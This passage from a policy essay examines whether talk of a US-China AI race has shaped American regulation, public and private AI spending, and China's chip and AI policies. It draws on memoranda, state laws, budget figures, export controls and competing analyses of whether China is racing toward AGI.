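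In June Trump issued a broader memorandum on AI and national security that partly offsets Hegseth's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Trump's memorandum requires systems to be secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and possible to shut off when they go wrong. It also plans for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. The memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A commander could now cite Hegseth's memorandum to waive a test or Trump's to insist on it. Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in statutes, so Congress could settle the matter by putting the tests into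 law.

### Campaigns against state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Other opponents, including Nancy Pelosi and several fellow Californian Democrats in Congress, worried about its effect on the state's technology industry.

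Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention China, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was thinking about competition, though more about keeping companies in California than about keeping America ahead. The China argument may have helped build opposition to the bill, but nothing in his stated reasons shows that it persuaded him.

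In 2025 opponents of state laws asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. The House included a ten-year moratorium in its version of Trump's budget bill. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies, and the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China. Its head said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

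On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was larger than the real opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it had no chance. Still, the race argument failed when it should have been most persuasive, less than six months after DeepSeek's release had alarmed Washington. Republican governors, and attorneys general from both parties, wanted to keep their states' powers, and some senators feared losing laws that protected children and musicians. Supporters had more success with President Trump, who in December 2025 signed an order that Sacks had helped to shape. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous.

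States still passed AI safety laws. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing serious risks, report dangerous incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act that December, days after Trump's order. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

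Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 in 2025, when race talk was louder after DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan. The governor and the state were the same, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have made them test their models and exposed them to lawsuits if they were careless. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the industry fought it much less fiercely. Hochul also negotiated changes that brought New York's bill closer to California's. What a rule would cost companies, and how hard they fought it, predicts these outcomes better than the amount of race talk does. The comparison doesn't show whether the China argument helped make SB 53 weaker than SB 1047.

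Transformer's history places these campaigns in a longer sequence, drawing on a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors of how the technology industry has used the race argument since 2017. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies then cited China to argue for more military AI, and in 2022 the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips partly to keep China from reaching AGI first. The argument has outlasted several of the policies it was used to support, and by 2025 it was being used to support looser rules at home.

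The article discloses the authors' connections to one side of this history. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), backed CSET and RAND, two think tanks that helped shape the chip controls. It also funds the centre where the article's author works, supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. One of the study's other authors edits Transformer. Readers might expect the authors to go easier on people who used the China argument for chip controls than on those who used it against safety rules. The article criticises both groups, but it gives much more detail about the second group's investments and donations.

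### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Trump answered Amodei's call for slower AI development with "whoever wins AI wins". No bill or order was waiting for a signature, so nobody can say that his reply blocked a rule. It may have discouraged officials from drafting one, but that would leave little evidence.

Amodei also fears falling behind China, so his essay is a test of whether someone can accept most of the race argument and still ask for restraint. But he had a self-interested reason to ask for it, because Anthropic had one of the strongest AI models and a slowdown that bound every company would have protected its position. In the formal models, too, a company can gain when rules slow its rivals.

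By November Trump had softened his answer. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. In May and September he had cited the US lead as a reason to reject restraint, but now he made preserving it a condition for accepting restraint. That is close in principle to Amodei's view. The two men could still disagree about almost every actual rule, because Trump did not say how far behind would be too far or how to measure it.

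His remark fits his actions in June better than his statements in September. He had already signed an order for reviews and held back Anthropic's models, so the change in November may have been mostly in how he talked.

### Persuasion or cover

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the 2025 legal study, holds that the race argument both persuades people and serves their interests. It describes a "regulation sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe dominance will bring security. The study argues that they gain little because no lead lasts, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. In its view, each country is left with weaker rules and a rival about as close as before. It argues that the belief persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

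The study is more convincing about what governments would gain by sacrificing safety for speed than about how often they do it. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 fits its description, and so does much of Hegseth's memo. But California and New York added rules as the race rhetoric intensified, and the federal government had a system of reviews by August 2026. The reviews are voluntary and secret, so they may prove weak, but they are the opposite of what steadily trading safety for speed would produce.

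The main evidence that the race argument persuaded leaders comes from 21 May. Trump's staff expected him to sign, but Sacks warned him about China, among other things, and Trump then gave the lead over China as his reason for not signing. However, he and others applied the argument inconsistently, which suggests it was cover for decisions made for other reasons. Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days later, and his administration soon took two leading American models off the market. Sacks's allies and opponents both cited China. Hegseth cited the race when he demanded speed, but gave another reason for demanding models without usage restrictions.

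These two explanations can both be true of one decision. Someone who dislikes regulation will easily believe that a rule helps China, and may be sincere. On balance, the race argument seems to have helped people who already opposed a rule to delay or narrow it, and much less often to have turned supporters into opponents. It was weakest against officials who had their own reasons to want a rule, such as Bessent, who feared attacks on banks, and the governors defending their states' powers.

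The race argument may have its largest effect earlier, before there is a rule to dispute. Some of Trump's allies wanted compulsory testing, but the officials who wrote the May draft had made the review voluntary and added a clause forbidding licences before Sacks phoned the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary cooperation has become the most this administration will consider, rather than the least. If drafters leave out stronger rules because they expect someone to say that China will win, the argument has influenced policy without anyone making it. To trace that effect, researchers would need the early drafts and the officials' reasons for discarding them, rather than accounts of the last day's phone calls.

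## Whether race talk moves money

People who used the race argument to ask for public money usually named a sum, so one can compare that sum with what legislators later provided. The evidence about private money is less direct because companies, which spend far more on AI than governments do, seldom publish their full reasons for spending it.

### What the 2021 commission asked for

The most ambitious early request came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *Foundations of Future Defense*, the commission asked the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, about five times the $1.5 billion it was then spending. The commission argued that China and Russia both expected AI to offset America's military advantage. Marine Corps Times (2021)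 gives 2025 as the target date and quotes the vice-chair, Robert Work, warning that the plan "will be expensive".

The target for civilian research was steeper. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation* asked Congress to double federal funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026 (American fiscal years begin the previous October). The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, publishes figures for the funding that followed. Halving $32 billion for each year before fiscal 2026 gives the amounts the commission proposed.

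| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal civilian AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion (enacted) |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (requested) |

Funding had roughly tripled since 2020, although some of the increase came from NITRD counting the national AI research institutes for the first time in its report for fiscal 2022. Funding then stopped growing, and the first full budget after ChatGPT's release was slightly smaller than the one before, while politicians of both parties were talking about China and AI more than ever.

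The commission had more success with proposals that did not need billions of dollars from Congress. It had urged tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment, and the Biden administration imposed broad controls in 2022. Transformer traces part of that policy to people such as Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission before moving to the White House.

The commission cited Sputnik as a precedent in a footnote, but the figures there show that federal research spending was already rising fast before the satellite went up in 1957. Spending rose from 0.72 per cent of GDP in 1953 to 1.3 per cent in 1957, then peaked at 1.86 per cent in 1964. Its share of GDP therefore grew slightly more in the four years before Sputnik than in the seven years after. The alarm of 1957 did accelerate some programmes, above all NASA's.

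### Counting the Pentagon's AI budget

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, while Palantir and the data company Scale AI were citing China to argue for more. But the 2021 figure is uncertain. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites a Congressional Research Service report that put the Pentagon's proposed unclassified AI investment for that year at $2.5 billion. The commission estimated $1.5 billion and warned of "significant, difficult to estimate margins of error".

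AI spending appears to have more than doubled by 2024 if the starting point is the lowest figure, but to have fallen if it is the highest. Both comparisons are unreliable because the figures don't measure the same thing. AI is often one component of a ship, a drone or an accounting system, and officials have to decide how much of the price to count.

Roll Call's *Pentagon's priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024) gives a more consistent series of $874 million for 2022, $1.1 billion for 2023 and the $1.8 billion requested for 2024. The figures grew rapidly, but the 2024 request was less than a quarter of what the commission had wanted by 2025, and about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's total request.

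It was also only a request. In early March 2024, five months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not passed a full-year defence budget. The Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said his office had to "cannibalize some things" to keep others going. He did not blame hostility to AI, and called Congress "our friends". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was arguing that America had to stay ahead of all its adversaries in AI. The money was late because of a general budget dispute, which the race argument had not settled.

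Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested another limit. He thought the AI budget should perhaps grow faster, but only as fast as the Pentagon could use the money well.

Comparisons with China's spending were no more reliable. A security-industry executive told Fox News that the $1.8 billion would help America keep up in "the arms race of our generation" and bring it close to the $1.6 billion that China was reportedly spending on military AI. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang was then head of Scale AI, which won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The executive and Wang may have been counting different things, but both comparisons supported a bigger American budget.

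### The requests of 2026

Pentagon requests then grew enormously, partly because the department changed what it counted. The fiscal 2026 budget was the first to give autonomous systems their own category, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned or remotely flown aircraft. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how scattered the money was. Comparing the $13.4 billion with the $1.8 billion for 2024 would wrongly suggest that AI spending rose sevenfold.

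The next budget request is a better test. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon that military AI was a race in which "speed wins". By April, according to Breaking Defense (2026), the department was asking for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the $350 billion reconciliation package also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

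Congress provided very little of this, although the president's party controlled both chambers. House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence in July, and the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably a dead end, though he hoped to find the money in "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

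Many of the objections were to the method. House appropriators called paying for recurring purchases with a separate bill "risky and uncoordinated." MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* shows that they still gave the drone group $1 billion, more than four times the previous year's amount. The Senate's bill added $3 billion for the group. So the Pentagon may have gained something by asking for a huge sum, even if it got a small fraction.

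That increase is hard to attribute to the race with China, because the United States had spent much of 2026 at war with Iran. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, did not mention AI when he described the case for the $350 billion to reporters. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* quotes him relaying defence hawks' warning that "we're running out of everything". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first in a list of four adversaries, but the failings it describes are thin stocks of munitions, limited factories and slow purchasing. Lawmakers had more reason to fund drones than data centres because they could see drones being used.

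### Manhattan Projects

In November 2024, the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The original Manhattan Project had an enormous budget, but the commission gave no specific investment strategy for its proposal, as Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

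Two of the commissioners were still discussing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI with Axios (2025) the following February. But in its next annual report the commission asked for a sweeping programme to stay ahead of China in quantum technology. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission warned about "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)", with AI now in parentheses.

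The closest thing to a government AI project of that kind is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is using AI on 26 problems, including fusion power, water supplies and the clean-up of nuclear waste, but is not trying to build AGI as part of the mission. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the mission, pointed out that the Manhattan Project, by contrast, had a single goal.

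The department gave out $320 million for a shared research platform and invited bids for another $294 million. Most of this came from its regular budget, including work that its Office of Science was already funding. At most $265 million was new money, from Trump's 2025 budget law. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission. FedScoop reports that the same request would cut the Office of Science by 13 per cent, to $7.1 billion. The cut, about $1.1 billion, is almost as much as the new office would receive. The House signalled that it would not provide the $1.2 billion.

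The official total is much larger. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted commitments from more than 15 agencies, but did not say how much of the money was new. According to GovCon Wire, the National Science Foundation promised $380 million for automated laboratories, and the Pentagon said it was on track to commit more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. Agencies have good reason to describe existing work in terms the president favours, so the administration's race language could have helped to relabel and redirect research money without adding much to it.

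In 2017, seven years before the commission used the same comparison to ask for money, Sam Altman sought public funding for OpenAI by describing a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". When intelligence officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things", according to New Yorker reporting summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official looked into the claim and dismissed it as a sales pitch, but that is one person's judgement, and Altman may have been repeating a rumour that he believed. The request failed, and OpenAI's billions came from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

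In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term. The Japan Times (2025) describes this as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the administration's AI plans, and this time he was offering private money instead of asking for public money.

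### France and South Korea

Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to put $500 billion into American data centres over four years, at the White House on 21 January 2025. Less than three weeks later, on the eve of the Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France and called it the country's equivalent of Stargate. France has about a fifth of America's population, so the two sums were similar per person.

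Like Stargate, the French total was mainly private money that investors intended to spend over several years. Much of it was to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. The American announcement very probably influenced how Macron presented the French one, and perhaps how eagerly his staff added up the pledges. It is less likely to have created the pledges, because deals this large take months to negotiate and France could offer investors plentiful nuclear electricity, which is scarce elsewhere.

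In South Korea, Lee campaigned for president in 2025 on a promise of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) in AI investment, which also combined public and private money. Part of it soon appeared in a proposed budget. That November, Lee asked lawmakers for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 3.3 trillion of the year before, and told them that a country one day late in AI would fall a generation behind. The request was roughly $7 billion, twice what the US government requested for civilian AI research in 2025, though South Korea's economy is far smaller. The Korean figure covers much more than research, including computing equipment and help for companies that adopt AI, so the real difference is smaller.

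Korea is the best case for the view that race talk moves public money, because the speech and the request came together and the increase was large. But Lee's party held a majority, so he did not have to persuade a hostile legislature, and he had already won an election on the promise. Korea also sells the memory chips that AI data centres need, which gives any Korean government a reason to spend on AI whether or not it sees AI as a race.

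### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia

American companies spend so much on AI that even a successful campaign for public money would add little to the total. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025. That figure covers buildings and equipment for the whole company, but it is more than 20 times the federal request for civilian AI research that year. If race talk has a large effect on AI spending, it must be by changing what companies spend.

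DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model on 20 January 2025 looks like a good test of whether race talk moves money. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, called the model "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then.

Investors sold Nvidia because DeepSeek said it had trained a strong model cheaply, which suggested that the world might need fewer chips than they had thought. Had they taken the Sputnik comparison literally, they should have bought the stock, because the first Sputnik led to a surge of American spending on rockets and a second should have led to a surge of spending on chips. On that day, at least, news about costs mattered far more to investors than the prospect of a national effort to beat China.

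Economists use event studies to measure such reactions. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then treat the rest of its movement that day as the effect of the news. The American market fell about 1.5 per cent on 27 January. Even if Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, this explains only 3 percentage points of its 17 per cent fall. But the calculation measures the combined effect of everything investors learned about DeepSeek, so it cannot separate the effect of the "Sputnik" label from that of the news about costs.

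The big technology companies did not cut their spending plans. Two of them had announced large increases before shares fell. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June, and Zuckerberg promised $60 billion to $65 billion for Meta on 24 January, after DeepSeek's release. Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans in the first week of February. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon planned to spend roughly $100 billion. Meta raised its range to between $64 billion and $72 billion in April, partly because it expected equipment to cost more, and Alphabet raised its plan to $85 billion in July, citing demand from its cloud customers.

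A Chinese success may have frightened American companies into spending more, but other explanations fit this sequence equally well. Spending was already rising steeply before anyone outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, and Microsoft made its spending plan before the Chinese success that supposedly prompted it.

### Why companies kept building

Commercial rivalry is the simplest alternative explanation for AI spending. In July 2024, six months before the DeepSeek alarm, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Hegseth makes a similar argument about moving too slowly, but he is concerned with an enemy rather than a business competitor such as Microsoft. A company can reason as Pichai did without considering China, because the competitor most likely to take Google's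 customers is in California or Washington state.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also pointed to demand, all saying during 2025 that customers wanted more computing than the companies could supply. Signed contracts are better evidence than speeches because they commit customers to pay. But many of the largest contracts came from AI developers such as OpenAI, which were relying on investors to cover future bills. Their demand depends partly on investors' beliefs about AI, which talk of a race could influence.

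A third motive is belief in returns to scale, the expectation that training a model with more computing power will predictably improve it. Cheaper methods do not necessarily weaken this belief. As the DeepSeek news spread, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. By this reasoning, DeepSeek would have been a reason to build more data centres even if it had been American.

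Some private money followed the race argument. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an essay that the free world's survival was at stake, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computers and power stations to beat China. He then started a hedge fund, which, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is small compared with the companies' own spending. Its investments would also pay off if companies built the data centres for purely commercial reasons, so investors could have joined without accepting his argument about China.

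Capital spending kept growing in 2026. Early in the year Amazon forecast that it would spend about $200 billion, and Alphabet forecast between $175 billion and $185 billion, around twice what it had spent in 2025. Trump made "whoever wins AI wins" a slogan in September, but AI shares fell sharply that autumn even though the rhetoric was as strong as it had ever been. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing and returns. Calling AI a race does not address either worry. A country may be glad to have the data centres even if the shareholders who paid for them lose money, as the public was glad of railways whose builders went bankrupt.

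Investors also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. This suggests that race talk can affect private spending indirectly, by helping to persuade governments to grant the permits, land and power connections that data centres need. Companies would then spend more because of the rhetoric even if nobody on their boards believed it. The effect would be largest where permits and electricity limit construction, and close to zero where the limit is a shortage of chips.

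Falling share prices do not immediately reduce capital spending. Amazon and Alphabet can pay for much of their building from profits, but companies that borrow to build depend on lenders' confidence. If the borrowers cut back first while the rhetoric stays the same, that will suggest that the availability of finance determines how fast companies build. If all of them keep building through a long fall in their shares, rivalry or real conviction about AI will be a more likely explanation.

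The most useful data for separating these explanations further would be the papers that directors see before they approve a data centre. These would show whether China appears in the case for building it or only in the press release. Lawsuits sometimes make such papers public. Researchers could also compare the dates of chip orders with those of signed customer contracts, rivals' announcements and news from China to see which the orders follow most closely.

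Event studies would be more informative on days when the rhetoric changed but the technology did not. Trump's decision in May 2026 not to sign the order on AI reviews is unsuitable because it also changed the rules investors expected. His speech to the United Nations that September is a better candidate, although investors had heard the slogan before and may have learned nothing from it. A more revealing case would be a president known for race talk suddenly dropping it while leaving permits, contracts and export rules unchanged. The response of chip shares, and later of chip orders, would show how much of the spending had depended on the rhetoric.

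## How China hears the rhetoric, and whether the race is real

American talk of an AI race can help create one only if Chinese officials respond by speeding up. Their plans and speeches show what they say they want from AI, and the dates of their decisions give some idea of what prompted them.

### What China has planned

In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set out to build a first-mover advantage for China. It aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for laws, ethical rules and safety supervision. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, cites the plan's English translation and later speeches by Chinese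 leaders.

The State Council issued its AI plan six weeks before Putin's "ruler of the world" remark to schoolchildren, so China's leaders were talking about competition in AI before most of the famous foreign speeches. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The race frame is therefore not a purely American invention. But the plan set targets for research and industry, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and did not describe a system that would let China dominate other countries permanently.

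Later plans moved further towards using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set a target for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer reports that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

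Public plans are imperfect evidence of what a government intends. A plan for putting AI into factories and hospitals would not disclose a secret weapons programme, and the American government did not announce the Manhattan Project. But a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require the government to pool much of the country's computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that.

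Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. They have had less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors, including its stock-market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world, whereas most American developers are betting on larger models and more computing power.

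Xi's emphasis varies with his audience, as Lee's does in South Korea. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. In July 2026, at an international conference in Shanghai, he spoke about building a "just and equitable" system for governing AI worldwide. The second message is also competitive in a way, because it appeals to countries that don't want to depend on the United States.

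### Chips, minerals and insults

The clearest sequence of action and reaction concerns chips. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Three weeks later the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

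| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment | |
| May–July 2023 | | Bars the American company Micron's chips from critical infrastructure; announces export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | |
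| May 2024 | | Sets up a third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |
| 2–3 December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists 140 more companies and organisations | Bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| July 2025 | Lets Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip made for China | Summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 |
| 29 September–9 October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Announces sweeping controls on rare-earth exports |
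| November 2025 | Delays the subsidiary rule for a year | Agrees to drop the rare-earth controls, according to the White House |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightens the limits again, including on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad | |

China responded to some of these measures within days. The mineral ban came one day after the American restrictions of December 2024, and the rare-earth controls came ten days after the subsidiary rule. The responses also resembled the American measures in content, since China retaliated against chip companies and withheld materials that American manufacturers need. When the two governments made a truce, they bargained over these same measures, and neither side's listed commitments included a promise to stop talking about winning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises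 to end the mineral controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. In return, the United States delayed enforcing the subsidiary rule, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls. It set up its first state chip fund in 2014, before the American debate about an AI race began. The third fund was about as large as the first two combined, so the controls probably made an existing effort bigger and more urgent.

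Loosening the controls did not reverse that effort. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted that China would ban such chips from government and defence purchasing and push harder to make its own. By November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's better H200 chip under licence, but Treasury Secretary Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" and thought China was trying to build its own supply. Having seen the United States cut off chips, Chinese officials had good reason not to depend on American chips again, whatever American leaders said.

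In one case, what an official said seems to have mattered separately from the policy. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones. The Financial Times reported the next month that senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. Lutnick was explaining a loosening of the restrictions, so the restrictions alone can't account for the reaction. But the remarks gave offence by suggesting that the United States wanted to keep China dependent, not by describing China as a rival in a race.

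More often the words and the controls worked together. Chinese officials might have believed the American explanation that the controls were aimed at military uses if Sullivan's speech had not given them reason to conclude that the United States meant to hold back the whole Chinese industry. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, an English-language article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, compares today's restrictions with the Western embargo on high technology during the Cold War and calls talk of a Chinese AI threat "hysterical". The article shows what the party wants foreigners to hear, but it does treat the talk and the restrictions as parts of one policy.

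*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes the controls and China's responses as a snowball, in which the United States takes harsher steps to protect its lead and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. If that is right, the danger includes a wider conflict as well as careless AI development. The truce of November 2025 shows that this escalation can pause when each side holds something the other needs.

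### After the American plan

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is a better test of how China responds to the rhetoric itself, because the United States was relaxing its chip controls at the time. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the renewed chip sales to China angered national security experts in Washington.

China did not respond to the American plan with a race of its own. On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later, China published a national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative. Officials must have drafted much of both before they saw the American plan, so neither is simply a reply to it. Still, if a declaration about "global dominance" could quickly push China into a race for superintelligence, one would expect some sign of it in the strategy, which came out five weeks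 after the declaration.

Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant in Shanghai complain that the plan's opening line undercut advocates of safety in China. Such documents would not show this effect, because an official who drops a proposal for fear that colleagues will call it naive leaves no public record. But the account is second-hand, and people who want a foreign government to change its policy have reason to stress the policy's harm. Safety advocates in China also did not lose every argument. That September, Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework, which named preventing a loss of control over AI as one of its principles. The remark is plausible evidence that American rhetoric made the advocates' work harder, but not that it changed Chinese policy.

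### The case that the race is a fiction

The fullest argument that China is not racing comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between US companies, and that many people who describe it as a race with China stand to gain from the investment and lighter rules that such talk encourages.

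He thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely, so his word "fiction" refers to what China is doing now. He also worries that governments will disagree about how much is at stake. He suggests that mutually assured destruction might not have worked in the Cold War if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do. If American leaders expect superintelligence and Chinese leaders expect better factories, each side may misjudge which steps the other will consider intolerable.

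Arbel and Tokson argued in Lawfare in May 2026 that even if China were racing, knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead in AI to last. In their view, the only permanent victory would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. If American leaders want that, they write, those leaders should say so instead of speaking of a race. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, but think the government should weigh it against safety, as it does for medicines or cars.

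In a paper of October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also point out that the United States has sold China powerful chips, which a government wholly committed to racing would hardly do. They warn that in a real race the United States might lose, the two countries might go to war, or both might lose control of the AI they built. The last danger gives rivals a shared interest, since no state gains if its rival's superintelligence escapes. They recommend sharing safety research, as the United States did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

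These works are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Transformer's history is based on a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their account of the race narrative. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. These works may well be right about China, but much of their evidence comes from the same public documents and a small group of specialists.

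### The case that China will wake up

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the opposing view in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, in which a lead of only months could give one country overwhelming military power, even against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

On this view, China's present calm is not reassuring. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to realise what AGI meant and mobilise, and thought it could then put up "a very serious fight". A government can change its intentions much faster than another country can build power stations and data centres, so waiting for proof that China is racing could mean starting too late. A government that decided to race would also have good reason to hide it.

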